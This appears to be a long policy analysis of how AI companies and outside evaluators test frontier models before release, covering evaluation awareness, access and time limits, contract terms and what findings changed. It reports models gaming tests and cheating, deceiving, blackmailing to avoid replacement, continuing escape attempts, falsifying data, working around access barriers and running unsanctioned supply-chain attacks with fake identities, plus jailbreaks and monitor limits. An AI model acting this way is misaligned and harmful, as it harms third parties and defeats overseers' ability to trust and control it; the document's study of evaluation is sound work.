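Anthropic withheld the Haiku 4.5 results because of evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. This can arise without anyone intending it, because test scenarios are often tidy, dramatic or repetitive, and a capable model can notice. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) gives an early example, in which Claude 3.7 correctly recognised a test and decided against misbehaving. The paper argues that tests which ignore this possibility are likely to become uninformative.

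Most checks for deliberate gaming do not help when a model recognises that it is being tested. Private questions may still look like a test, and comparing the submitted model with the released one will not reveal the problem, because both will recognise the same scenario equally readily. Testers can count how often a model mentions being tested in its written reasoning, but it may recognise a test without writing that down. They can also compare its behaviour in runs where it does and does not mention a test, or build tests from records of real work.

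In April 2026, Meta launched Muse Spark even though Apollo Research, a firm that tests models for deception, had found that it showed the highest rate of evaluation awareness the firm had seen in any model. Meta investigated and found initial evidence that this awareness might change the model's behaviour on a small subset of alignment tests. Kahn reports that Meta concluded this was "not a blocking concern for release". That may have been right for a model with modest abilities, but Meta had less evidence about how the model would behave than its scores suggested.

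### GPT-6 Astra's alignment scores

OpenAI relied more openly on such scores. In the system card, it cites Astra's results on alignment tests as a reason for confidence in releasing the model, although Astra had become harder to monitor.

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI wrote a "honeypot" test. Testers gave the model extremely hard hacking problems and planted an easier target in the surrounding infrastructure, which the model was not authorised to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous model, mounted a substantial attack on the planted target in 55.4% of runs. Astra never did, and it solved the assigned problem legitimately in 1.3% of runs.

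Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers who investigated the Hugging Face incident, was not reassured. Transformer quotes him as saying that a drop from a high rate to about zero on specific misbehaviours suggested "whack-a-mole", in which OpenAI covered up particular problems without fixing their cause. The test also closely resembled an incident that OpenAI badly wanted to avoid repeating. Astra's reasoning in the test contained a lot of discussion of how it was being assessed, mostly about whether the task was intentionally impossible. OpenAI writes that tests with this kind of reasoning can be treated like tests the model saw in training.

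Six days after the launch, OpenAI revised the card. It said that it had not built training environments to target the honeypot test or reproduce the incident, although it had penalised cheating in other tasks. It added that finding no failures in a test does not show that the model is reliable elsewhere. To reduce confusion, it removed a chart comparing models' reasoning about assessment, and it added examples of that reasoning. On 22 September it said that it had updated some of its alignment tests and gave Astra's results on the new versions in an appendix. The change log lists no correction to the honeypot score, and the revisions mainly narrowed what readers should conclude from it.

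Other tests give some support to both sides. After Astra's training ended, OpenAI wrote a test of whether models would work around barriers such as an access-denied message. Sol's rate of doing so was 64% and Astra's was 19%, a drop that is hard to explain as practice for that particular test. But the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, wrote a simulation of a hard hacking exercise in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, so it might have behaved better in a real one. The Institute did not assume that it would, because in earlier incidents other companies' models had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated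 before attacking.

Apollo found very little misbehaviour by Astra. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. But across Apollo's tests, Astra mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. Because of this, and because it had only three days for testing, Apollo concluded that the low rates "do not provide substantial evidence about the model's alignment or misalignment". Transformer quoted this conclusion but left out the time limit, which made evaluation awareness look like the only problem.

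OpenAI's simulation of internal coding work, despite its limits, is a firmer basis for a release decision than a perfect score on the honeypot. The simulation replayed real past tasks and produced 34 flags for serious misbehaviour by Astra and 73 by Sol. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of these tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI excluded every task where either model showed this awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. However, the models may have been aware of a test without writing it down, and the simulation covers only ordinary coding work inside one company.

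## Testing by outsiders before release: access, time and contract terms

Before an outside test begins, the evaluator and the company agree on terms that limit what the test can show, however good its questions are. These terms cover which version of the model the evaluator will get, how much of the model's reasoning it can read, how many queries it may send, how long it has, who pays and who may publish. Apollo drew no conclusion from the low rates of misbehaviour it found in GPT-6 Astra, partly because it had only three days to test the model.

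Outside testers used to get much less access to models before release. In an early post, AI Lab Watch reported that METR had tested GPT-4 and Claude 2 before their release in 2023 but seemed to have had no special access since. At the time, AI Lab Watch found only one recent case of a company sharing a model with an evaluator before launch. By contrast, at least four outside groups tested Astra before it went on sale.

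### The version and the view of it

Evaluators often test a checkpoint that differs from the model the public gets. METR tested an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5, and the UK AI Security Institute tested an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4.6. Findings about a checkpoint apply to the released model only if the two behave alike. The Institute later confirmed that its conclusions about Opus 4.6 seemed to hold for the final model.

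Safeguards are harder to test in advance because a company can still change them in the last days before launch. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reported that the Institute could not properly verify how well the final configuration of GPT-5.5's safeguards worked. Transformer concluded that the public had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release. That is fair for the safeguards but slightly overstated for the model as a whole, since SecureBio had tested its biology capabilities.

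An evaluator who wants to know what a model can do needs a version without safeguards, because refusals can hide its abilities. AI Lab Watch also argues for deeper access because if evaluators fail to get dangerous help from a model with fewer protections than users face, users will probably fail too. To estimate what a thief could do with a stolen model, the evaluator needs as much access as the thief would have. For Astra, SecureBio had ordinary and helpful-only checkpoints as well as two configurations with safeguards, so it could study both the model's abilities and its refusals.

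Reading a model's reasoning helps an evaluator tell whether the model cannot do a task, is refusing to, or is deliberately underperforming. Apollo could read Astra's reasoning on two of its three days. It could not read the reasoning of the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, so it had to compare how often Astra mentioned being tested with the rate for the older GPT-5.5. Summaries of the reasoning are a poor substitute. According to OpenAI, the UK Institute found that up to 80% of them were missing in long simulated hacking runs with Astra.

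All of this is "black-box" access, in which the evaluator sends prompts and reads the responses. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes it from two deeper kinds. With "grey-box" access, evaluators can see some internal values, such as the probability the model assigns to each possible next word, and can train the model further on their own data. With "white-box" access, they can inspect and alter all of its internal workings. Further training can bring out abilities that the company's safety training had suppressed, and tests on a model's internals sometimes reveal behaviour that prompting misses. Deeper access therefore reduces false negatives, in which a test fails to find a danger that exists.

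Deeper access also gives evaluators more information that could leak, such as ways to bypass the safeguards or details of the model's design. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of this risk by keeping the model on their own servers and limiting what each evaluator can see. They suggest black-box access for minor updates, grey-box access for models with much greater abilities, and white-box access when the decision to launch depends on the result. The Future of Life Institute compared eight developers in 2025, and none reported giving outsiders white-box access.

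Evaluators also need information they cannot get by testing. METR (2026) tried to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup, and in one task it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. Counting the cheating as failure gave about 11 hours, and counting it as success gave more than 270 hours. Discarding the affected attempts gave 71 hours, with a range from 13 to 11,400 hours.

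METR considered none of these figures robust, but still concluded that Sol did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared, suggesting that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. The inference was reasonable, but relying on scores from OpenAI made the conclusion less independent of the company.

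### Queries and days

A behaviour that occurs rarely takes many runs to find. If a model misbehaves in a fraction *p* of runs, and the runs are independent, then

P(no misbehaviour in *n* runs) = (1 − *p*)ⁿ

In one of Apollo's scenarios, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs. At that rate, an evaluator limited to 500 runs would have a 43% chance of seeing no falsification, and would need about 1,760 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. Apollo could do 10,000 runs because OpenAI gave it high-throughput access. In July 2026, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that researchers often share a single connection with other testers and quickly reach its usage limit.

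Of these terms, evaluators and companies have documented time best. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, collects testing periods from system cards and METR's reports. miclchen used Claude Opus 4.6 for the research and checked some entries by hand. The table combines these periods with those that Anthropic gives for Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI gives for GPT-6 Astra. The last column converts each period into weekdays for comparison with the European Union's code of practice, which describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations.

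| Model | Released | Evaluator | Documented period | Weekdays, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | Most of the work in one week | 5 |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) | 10–15 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | Three weeks | 15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute, Apollo | Less than a week | At most 5 |
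| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | Two weeks | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | One-week window | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days | 6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Apollo | 3 days | At most 3 |

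None of these periods reaches 20 business days, though GPT-5 comes closest. METR first received the model four weeks (20 weekdays) before release, but its evaluation took three weeks, so whether GPT-5 met the standard depends on which period one counts. The 2026 periods are all short, but the table has no METR entry for that year, so the apparent decline may only reflect which evaluators disclosed their dates.

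Undisclosed periods could bias the table in either direction. In the Future of Life Institute's comparison, Google DeepMind reported giving an evaluator between three and five weeks of continuous access, and xAI reported more than five weeks. Neither company named the evaluators, so outsiders can't easily confirm the figures. If they are right, the table understates how much time the industry gives evaluators. But other companies may have disclosed nothing because their evaluators had even less time than the table shows.

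Charnock and colleagues say that evaluators with three weeks or less can run existing tests and find obvious weaknesses, but usually cannot design new tests or repeat failed ones. A short test is therefore better at finding a danger than at ruling one out. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body, discovered previously unknown flaws in real software in just one week with Claude Opus 4.6. The UK Institute found no sabotage of safety research in three working days, but warned that the model might sabotage such work extremely rarely or wait until it was confident of escaping notice.

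A longer testing period may delay the launch, and the company may keep changing the model, leaving evaluators with an outdated version. Deeper access can partly make up for a shorter period, for instance because word probabilities give steadier estimates from fewer samples, but evaluators also need time to use that access.

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for staff and outside groups to test its models from months to days, and that some testers of o3 had less than a week. METR described its own work on o3 as taking "only three weeks". For GPT-4, OpenAI had begun recruiting outside experts about seven months before release. OpenAI replied to the report that it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation, and that it balanced speed and thoroughness well. Both the report and the reply may be accurate, since automation speeds up running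 familiar tests much more than inventing new ones. Fifteen months after the report, evaluators again said, this time to Axios, that they had days instead of weeks.

Some evaluators think the public launch is too late a deadline for testing. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* points out that thieves can steal a model as soon as it exists, and that before release, employees can misuse it or it can misbehave. METR recommends testing for dangerous abilities before widespread internal use at the latest. Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, argued in July 2026 that a capable misaligned model would already cause harm during training or internal tests. Testing earlier would also relieve the pressure of a launch date, although evaluators would be testing a less finished model.

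### Apollo and Claude Opus 4.6

Apollo received a checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and another on 26 January. In preliminary tests, it found no egregious misalignment, but the model often mentioned that it was being evaluated. Apollo decided that it could learn little about the model's alignment without substantial new experiments, which would have taken significant time. It gave no formal assessment. In a summary that Apollo helped write and Anthropic published, Apollo warned readers not to treat its work as evidence about the model's alignment either way.

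Anthropic launched the model on 5 February, twelve days after Apollo received the first checkpoint. Apollo's testing time was shorter, according to miclchen. Nothing Anthropic has published suggests that the lack of a conclusion from Apollo delayed the launch or led to extra safeguards. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the release decision, and no rule required them to wait for Apollo's conclusion. Anthropic wrote that it remained interested in testing with Apollo and others.

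The remaining outside evidence on the model's alignment was limited and came mainly from three working days of testing by the UK Institute and from Andon Labs' simulation of a vending-machine business. Andon Labs had designed the simulation mainly to measure ability, but it saw the model fix prices and lie to customers about refunds. In the Institute's scenarios, the model mentioned being evaluated in only 2.3% of interactions, so the high rate Apollo saw may have depended partly on Apollo's scenarios. The Institute's tests were still not conclusive, because the model could tell a test from a real conversation 80% of the time when asked to compare the two.

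In a later sabotage risk report, which METR (2026) reviewed after the launch, Anthropic listed external testing among its grounds for finding no evidence of dangerous goals in the model. A post on the forum LessWrong, *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated*, complained that Anthropic had buried Apollo's result as a procedural footnote. That complaint is unfair, since Anthropic gave the result its own section and used wording that Apollo endorsed. But the post was right that the result seems to have had no consequences. A company could avoid this by deciding beforehand what it will do if an evaluator cannot reach a conclusion, such as allowing more time or adding monitoring.

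### Payment and publication

OpenAI offers all its outside assessors payment in money, free use of its models, or both, and some decline. It states that "no payment is ever contingent on the results", which removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but an evaluator that hopes for more work still has a reason not to upset the company. Evaluators who turn down the money may struggle to afford the tests. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a harder version of a popular hacking benchmark would require buying information about unpublished software flaws, at $50,000 to $100,000 per flaw.

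In November 2025 OpenAI published excerpts from its contracts with assessors. The contracts let assessors use their work for non-commercial research and publication if they reveal no confidential information and OpenAI approves the text in writing beforehand. Confidential information includes the assessor's own work for OpenAI, the output of any model that is not yet public and the terms of the contract. Some restrictions loosen once the model is released, and in one excerpt most of them expire after two years.

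OpenAI says that it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and METR's experience with GPT-5.6 Sol fits that account. METR had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential material, and METR changed neither its conclusions nor its tone after the review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and METR's conclusion about self-improvement relied partly on non-public benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. METR told readers not to treat its evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

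A company's right to approve a report before publication makes a favourable report less convincing, even if the company never suppresses a finding, because readers cannot know whether an unfavourable one would have appeared. The Future of Life Institute's comparison shows how much the terms varied in 2025, though it relies heavily on the companies' own survey answers.

| Developer and model | Deepest access reported | Longest continuous access | Publication |
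|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Early snapshots | Not stated | After company review and possible redaction |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Helpful-only or base model, without filters | Two to three weeks | After company review; no approval needed for separate tests of the released model |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Model without filters | Three to five weeks | Not stated; company staff rated the outputs and wrote internal reports |
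| xAI, Grok 4 | Helpful-only or base model, without filters | More than five weeks | After company review and possible redaction |
| Z.ai, GLM-4.6 | Helpful-only or base model, without filters | Not stated | Without company approval, after release |
| Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba | None mentioned | None mentioned | None mentioned |

Z.ai, a Chinese developer, reported the freest publication terms and no limit on queries. The only evaluator it named was a body under China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, so an evaluator that could publish without the company's approval was not necessarily independent of the state.

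The company writes the system card itself. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI lets evaluators check the facts in its summary of their findings, but has the final say over what goes into the card. A reader would therefore need a separate report from the evaluator to see what the evaluator chose to emphasize.

The contract may also cover what happens to the evaluator's private questions, since a company that kept them could train on them. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and Z.ai reported that they did not keep evaluators' prompts or the model's answers, and OpenAI offered this on request where technically feasible.

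### Access as a favour

METR obtained better terms for a pilot study of four companies' internal use of AI, which it ran in February and March 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning, and had no right to approve the public report. But any company could leave the study without METR disclosing it, and could redact information about itself. METR disclosed redactions only if it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk.

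In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR acknowledges that needing good relations with the companies affected its work. It was slow to object to redactions, tried not to invite comparisons between companies, and left out some unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that had little bearing on its main assessment. METR stands by its conclusions, and careful researchers might well have dropped those claims anyway. But readers cannot tell how many of these decisions METR would have made differently if the companies had been obliged to take part.

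Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios in July 2026 that because companies share their private models voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side". Chan thought this led to both short testing periods and limited access, since an evaluator that can lose all its access is in a weak position to ask for more.

Later that year, on 1 September, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to the UK AI Security Institute, according to a Financial Times report relayed in TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. The Institute is one of the best-equipped evaluators, and the newspaper described this as the first time a company had kept a major model from it before launch. The contents pages of Anthropic's system cards are consistent with the report. In June, Anthropic listed several tests by the Institute, covering hacking, alignment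 and the readability of the model's reasoning, but it listed none for the September model.

Anthropic did not explain the decision publicly. It still allowed outside testing, since it had given comparable American organisations access and METR's tests contributed to its system card. British officials feared that American companies were becoming more protectionist. The Institute had also been among the most direct critics of how AI agents behave, but no public evidence connects its criticism with the loss of access. The British government responded that the Institute still worked closely with the industry, "including Anthropic", and had recently tested Astra.

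Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called the omission a "worrying precedent" and noted that the Institute had more capacity overall than its American counterpart. Campaigner Ed Newton-Rex argued that an institute which relies on companies volunteering their models "has no teeth", and that governments should make independent testing compulsory. The omission shows that the Institute's access depended on Anthropic's consent, even after years of working together, though as TNW pointed out, one missed model does not show that the company had changed its policy.

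## What outside evaluators' findings have changed

An outside evaluator can only report what it finds, however good its access, and the company then decides what to do about it. For five models launched in 2025 and 2026, there is enough public information to compare what outsiders reported with what the company did next.

| Model and launch | What outsiders reported | When | What the company did | Place on the scale |
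|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | An early checkpoint deceived so often that Anthropic should not deploy it | During training | Retrained the model, then launched it | Model changed |
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | Ways past its safeguards | Before launch | Repaired the safeguards | Safeguards added |
| gpt-oss, August 2025 | Faults in OpenAI's own risk study | In the weeks before launch | Improved the study and launched | Disclosure only |
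| GPT-5.6, July 2026 | Government concern about cybersecurity | About a month before launch | Postponed the launch | Launch delayed |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Simulated attacks on targets outside its task | Before launch | Published the finding and launched | Disclosure only |

### Apollo's advice on Claude Opus 4

Apollo Research gave the bluntest advice of these evaluators. Anthropic had hired it to look for blind spots in Anthropic's own assessment of Claude Opus 4. Apollo tested an early checkpoint in scenarios that invited it to pursue a goal through deception or sabotage. In Anthropic's published summary, Apollo reported more strategic deception than in any frontier model it had previously studied. The checkpoint fabricated legal documents, left hidden notes for future copies of itself and tried to write self-spreading malware. It sometimes kept up the deception when Apollo asked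 follow-up questions.

Apollo advised against deploying the checkpoint "either internally or externally" because it schemed so often. Apollo did not think this scheming could cause a catastrophe. The checkpoint's attempts would probably have failed in practice, and it was worse than two earlier Claude models at sabotaging other AI systems.

Anthropic had seen similar behaviour in its own tests and blamed most of it on the checkpoint being far too obedient to harmful system prompts. For example, when a prompt told an early checkpoint that it was a shopping assistant for the dark web, it searched a simulated market for weapons-grade nuclear material. Most of Apollo's scenarios told the model to pursue a goal "at any cost", so an over-obedient model would do badly in them even if it had no aims of its own. Anthropic thought this explained the results "largely but not entirely". It also said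 that artificial details, such as a company called "SocialMedia Co.", made the absolute level of risk hard to judge, but it still called the increase over Claude Sonnet 3.7 highly concerning.

While looking for the cause, Anthropic found that it had accidentally left out the only fine-tuning dataset that contained harmful system prompts. It restored the dataset and made several other changes to training, because it did not think the omission was the whole explanation. In one test, Anthropic asked the model to run a medical-advice app that sold sham products. Early checkpoints complied almost every time, while the final model complied about as rarely as earlier Claude models had. Anthropic launched the model in May 2025 and applied stricter protections for a separate reason, the risk of biological weapons.

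The main objection to this account is that nobody ran Apollo's scenarios on the final model. Anthropic acknowledged that it had no such results and relied instead on similar scenarios from its own automated audit. It believed that the final model behaved roughly like other models on the market. Apollo had found a serious fault, but only Anthropic, which wanted to launch the model, judged that the fault was fixed.

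Anthropic's other results show why a second test would have been useful. In the blackmail test, the final model threatened the engineer in 84% of runs even when the AI system due to replace it shared its values. Earlier models did this less often. If the final model believed it had already begun escaping from Anthropic's servers, it generally continued. Anthropic saw this as another form of excessive obedience, but had trained against it only very late, so the behaviour remained. The final model might still have done well in Apollo's scenarios, but the retraining had not removed all such behaviour.

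A second test would also have been easier to interpret in 2025 than now. Anthropic's automated check of 414 audit transcripts from the final model found only five in which the model might have recognised the situation as artificial. Remarks to that effect were far more common when Apollo tested GPT-6 Astra the following year. Apollo had already written the scenarios for Claude Opus 4, so rerunning them need not have taken long.

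Apollo's advice concerned the early checkpoint, so releasing the retrained model did not go against it. There is no sign that the advice delayed the launch.

### Repairs to ChatGPT agent and to a risk study

OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent two months after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4. Before the launch, government testers found weaknesses in the agent's safeguards against biological misuse, and OpenAI strengthened them.

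Outside testing suits this kind of fault well because the tester hands over a working attack, which the company can try again after the repair. The tester and the company do not have to agree on how dangerous the model is. But the method deals only with attacks somebody has found, and a determined user may find others.

By the time Astra launched, OpenAI had a routine for this. Four private firms tried to break the model's safeguards, and could see which layer had blocked each attempt. OpenAI asked them for full records of their attacks so that it could reproduce them. An attack counted as severe only if it got past the company's policies and left the model able to do the harmful task well. According to OpenAI, none of the firms found an attack that met both criteria. OpenAI's own automated attackers, which had the advantage over ordinary users of being able to read the model's reasoning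 and the internal safeguard policies, did find new ways to get help with writing exploits. The company added protections against them.

Outside reviewers examined OpenAI's study of malicious retraining of gpt-oss. OpenAI gave them records of the model's test runs and details of the retraining method. A mistake in the study would have been hard to correct later, since OpenAI cannot recall a model that people have downloaded.

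According to the gpt-oss model card, outside reviewers made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that reviewers had marked as most urgent, and declined the rest. It added training data on fixing failed laboratory procedures, wrote a new test of that skill, and replaced an outdated version of a virology test.

The count alone is not very informative, because it gives a clearer sentence in the paper the same weight as a new experiment. The extra training data matters more, because it strengthened OpenAI's simulated attack and so made the finding that the retrained model stayed below the High threshold more convincing. The reviewers' work did not change that finding, and OpenAI released the model, so the only effect on the launch was better disclosure. But the stronger test could have put the model over the threshold, and nobody knew beforehand whether it would.

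### The postponement of GPT-5.6

The longest documented delay followed a government request. OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-5.6 in June 2026 but agreed to wait when the White House asked. Holmberg (2026), in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*, attributes the request to a general worry that advanced models can find software flaws that foreign armed forces or intelligence services could exploit. OpenAI launched the model on 9 July, after the White House had cleared the release.

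The role of testing in this case is unclear. Holmberg cites an Axios report that officials cleared the launch after technical testing and discussions with OpenAI's executives, but names no test, score or limit. On this account, concern about a whole class of models started the delay, and testing helped end it. An evaluator may have found something alarming in GPT-5.6 beforehand, but the public explanation does not rely on such a finding.

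It is just as hard to establish what changed during the delay. GPT-5.6 launched with stronger protections than earlier models, including new classifiers that watch patterns inside the model as it writes an answer. If the patterns suggest harmful content is coming, the system stops sending text to the user while a second check decides whether to block it. OpenAI had also improved its defences against universal jailbreaks, which work on many kinds of harmful request. When OpenAI described this work in September, it credited its own automated testing for finding those jailbreaks and did not mention the government's review. OpenAI may have done some of the work during the delay, but it could have planned all of it earlier.

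The request also carried more weight than a private evaluator's advice would have. That same month, the White House had ordered Anthropic to suspend use of its Fable and Mythos models on national security grounds, and eased those restrictions only about a week before GPT-5.6 launched. OpenAI complied but objected, saying this kind of government access should not become "the long-term default" because it kept the best tools from people who needed them.

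### The UK institute's simulations of GPT-6 Astra

The officials reviewing GPT-5.6 were mainly worried about people misusing a model, but that summer AI agents attacked real targets during a test run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI's *Incident Report* describes "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". OpenAI explains that the agents' task was to break into three connected simulated networks and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The instructions listed the networks they could attack and named several systems that were off limits. AISI had left internet access on so that agents could download tools, and had turned off the classifiers that block hacking. It identified 19 events, two involving GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest involving another company's models.

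AISI then built a safe version of this situation, the simulated hacking exercise that it gave Astra before release. Other AI models simulated the internet, so nothing Astra did could reach a real system. AISI wanted to see whether Astra would attempt a supply-chain attack, which means hiding malicious code in software that other people rely on.

OpenAI published the first results in Astra's system card on 3 September, the day of the launch. AISI published a fuller account on 28 September, and *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (Constantin, 2026) reports its figures.

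| Published | Conditions | Runs with an attack |
|---|---|---|
| 3 September | Instructions do not mention internet access | 60 of 499 (12%) |
| 3 September | Instructions more explicitly rule it out | 2 of 500 (0.4%) |
| 28 September | AISI's overall rate for full attacks | 29.2% |
| 28 September | The ten scenarios most likely to lead to an attack | 26 of 50 (52%) |
| 28 September | The same ten, with a clearer statement of what is off limits | 4 of 49 (8%) |

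The 12% and 29.2% figures may come from different scenarios or different definitions of an attack, so the increase does not show that Astra got worse. In both sets of results, clearer instructions prevented most attacks but not all.

In a typical run, Astra chose an outside software project, wrote malicious code for it, and submitted the code for review under invented identities. Sometimes it first sent harmless improvements to build trust, or used other fake accounts to post supportive comments. In some runs, it argued against security reviews that had correctly identified the problem.

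Astra often asked for permission (81%, according to the system card) but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated replies (27%). The replies told it to use its best judgement, and Astra sometimes treated this as approval even after noting that no human had written it. On a lenient reading, the replies did delegate the decision, but even a clear yes would not have justified the attack, because the user had no authority over a stranger's software project.

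AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) explains that the testers turned off the classifiers that should block such activity, to measure what the model would attempt by itself. The rates therefore do not describe the product customers use. Astra may also have behaved differently because it suspected it was in a simulation. AISI's other main finding about Astra's behaviour was that it never sabotaged AI safety research when given the opportunity.

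OpenAI's system card describes no change that the company made before launch because of the attacks. The closest thing to a response is the system that monitors Astra for misbehaviour in external use. It checks the model's reasoning and actions for signs that the model is going beyond the user's instructions, and it can pause or end a conversation. It could well catch an agent inventing contributors to a software project, but it runs alongside the model, so some harm can happen before it intervenes. It also cannot automatically pause certain requests from developers, because it cannot link them into one conversation.

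OpenAI had announced this monitoring on 1 September, two days before it published AISI's results. The announcement cites lessons from the Hugging Face incident, and the system card cites OpenAI's experience of using Astra internally. OpenAI had also delayed parts of Astra's development in August after that incident and its own cybersecurity tests. AISI tested the model before release, so OpenAI may have known the results while it was still preparing the monitoring. The results could have strengthened the case for the monitoring, but OpenAI has not said that they did.

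As far as the public evidence shows, the attacks led only to disclosure. By OpenAI's own account, this was a serious danger to leave to a general safeguard. The two main branches of its threat model for Astra are criminals using the model and the model taking harmful action that no authorised user requested. OpenAI gives attacks on outside targets as an example of the second.

AISI's later report includes a comparison missing from the system card. GPT-5.6 Sol completed a full attack in 6.3% of runs, while the older GPT-5.5 never did on a smaller set of tests. On this measure, Astra behaved considerably worse than the model it replaced, although OpenAI had launched it as better aligned. Part of the difference may be skill, because a weaker model could start an attack and fail to finish it, but AISI found that Astra also carried out a range of attack activities at a higher rate.

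Critics objected both to the launch and to how OpenAI presented it. Transformer called the launch irresponsible and cited AISI's results among its reasons. The software security company Socket complained in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that the launch announcement left out independent findings that contradicted its description of the model as much better behaved. OpenAI did describe the attacks in detail in the system card, which many companies might not have done, but far fewer people read a system card than an announcement.

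### Whether the companies would have acted anyway

A change that follows an outside finding might have happened without it. Anthropic said that Apollo's findings "largely mirrored" its own, which is plausible because its staff had independently seen early checkpoints agree to plan terrorist attacks. Apollo may have made the problem seem more urgent, but Anthropic would probably have retrained the model anyway.

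Companies can often say truthfully that they already knew, even when outside testing is worthwhile. The benefit comes from the faults that the company missed:

P(outsiders find a fault the company missed) = P(company misses it) × P(outsiders find it, given that the company missed it)

Suppose a company finds 80% of the serious faults in its models, and outside evaluators independently find 60%. Out of 100 serious faults, the outsiders would report 60, and the company would already know about 48 of them. It could truthfully say that it knew about four out of five reported faults, but outsiders are useful because they find the other 12, which the company missed. If they use the same methods as the company, they will tend to miss the same faults and so find fewer than 12 new ones.

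AISI's results on Astra are the clearest example of outsiders finding something that a company's own tests had not shown. Astra never attacked the planted target in OpenAI's honeypot test, but when AISI put it in a similar position with different temptations, it attacked in 12% of runs. This finding led to no documented change to the model or its safeguards, while Apollo's finding, which largely duplicated Anthropic's own, preceded extensive retraining. One likely reason is that Anthropic was still training Claude Opus 4 when it received Apollo's results, whereas OpenAI published AISI's on launch day with follow-up experiments still under way.

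The evidence that outside evaluators caused a change is stronger when the change closely matches what they reported. A fix that blocks a particular attack on ChatGPT agent is easy to trace to the testers who reported that attack, although OpenAI's own staff might have found it later. OpenAI states directly that feedback from the gpt-oss reviewers changed its retraining procedure. The delay to GPT-5.6 almost certainly would not have happened without the White House, because OpenAI objected to it. But a delay does not necessarily make a model safer, and there is little public evidence on whether this one did.

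A company could make the question much easier to answer by having its staff write a dated list, before they open an outside report, of the faults they already know about and the changes they have planned. Comparing the list with the report would show what the evaluators had added. This would take an hour or two, and the company could publish the comparison in the system card. The list would also let a company show that it had found a problem first.

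Without such records, outsiders have to rely on cases that mostly became public because a company chose to describe them. OpenAI, for example, requires its outside assessors to get written approval before they publish. Companies have reason to prefer stories in which they received a warning and dealt with it, so the public cases probably make them look more responsive than they are. But these cases may also understate evaluators' influence by leaving out its strongest effect. If a company abandoned a model because of an outside report, it would have no launch to explain and no system card to publish, so the decision might never become known.

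AISI's report on Astra is less open to this problem because AISI published its own account. The report came out 25 days after the launch, and the public could not see until then that Astra had attacked more often than its predecessor.

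## How tests strengthen or weaken internal safety staff

An internal or external test result affects a launch only if someone inside the company argues for acting on it. The people making that argument are often safety staff who cannot stop the launch themselves and whose colleagues have a product to ship. A public test can strengthen or weaken their case for delay.

An external test helps safety staff most when the company accepted it before anyone knew the score. Staff who want a delay can then point to a standard the company chose, as they can with a published limit. Scores from other models also make a result easier to explain. Few executives would know whether a failure rate of 33% is bad, but any of them could see that it is much worse than another model's 2%. Comparisons can also weaken the case for caution, as when xAI cited the scores of the best models as a reason not to add hacking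 safeguards to Grok 4.20.

When a company ignores a published standard, outsiders can cite the violation. In July 2026, AI safety experts told Fortune (2026) that the OpenAI models behind the break-in at Hugging Face might have reached a level of risk at which OpenAI's own policy required a temporary pause. The experts relied on a threshold described in words, not a benchmark score, but an OpenAI employee could now cite them when making the same argument internally. OpenAI paused some of its training the next month, partly because of the break-in, but how much the criticism contributed is not publicly known.

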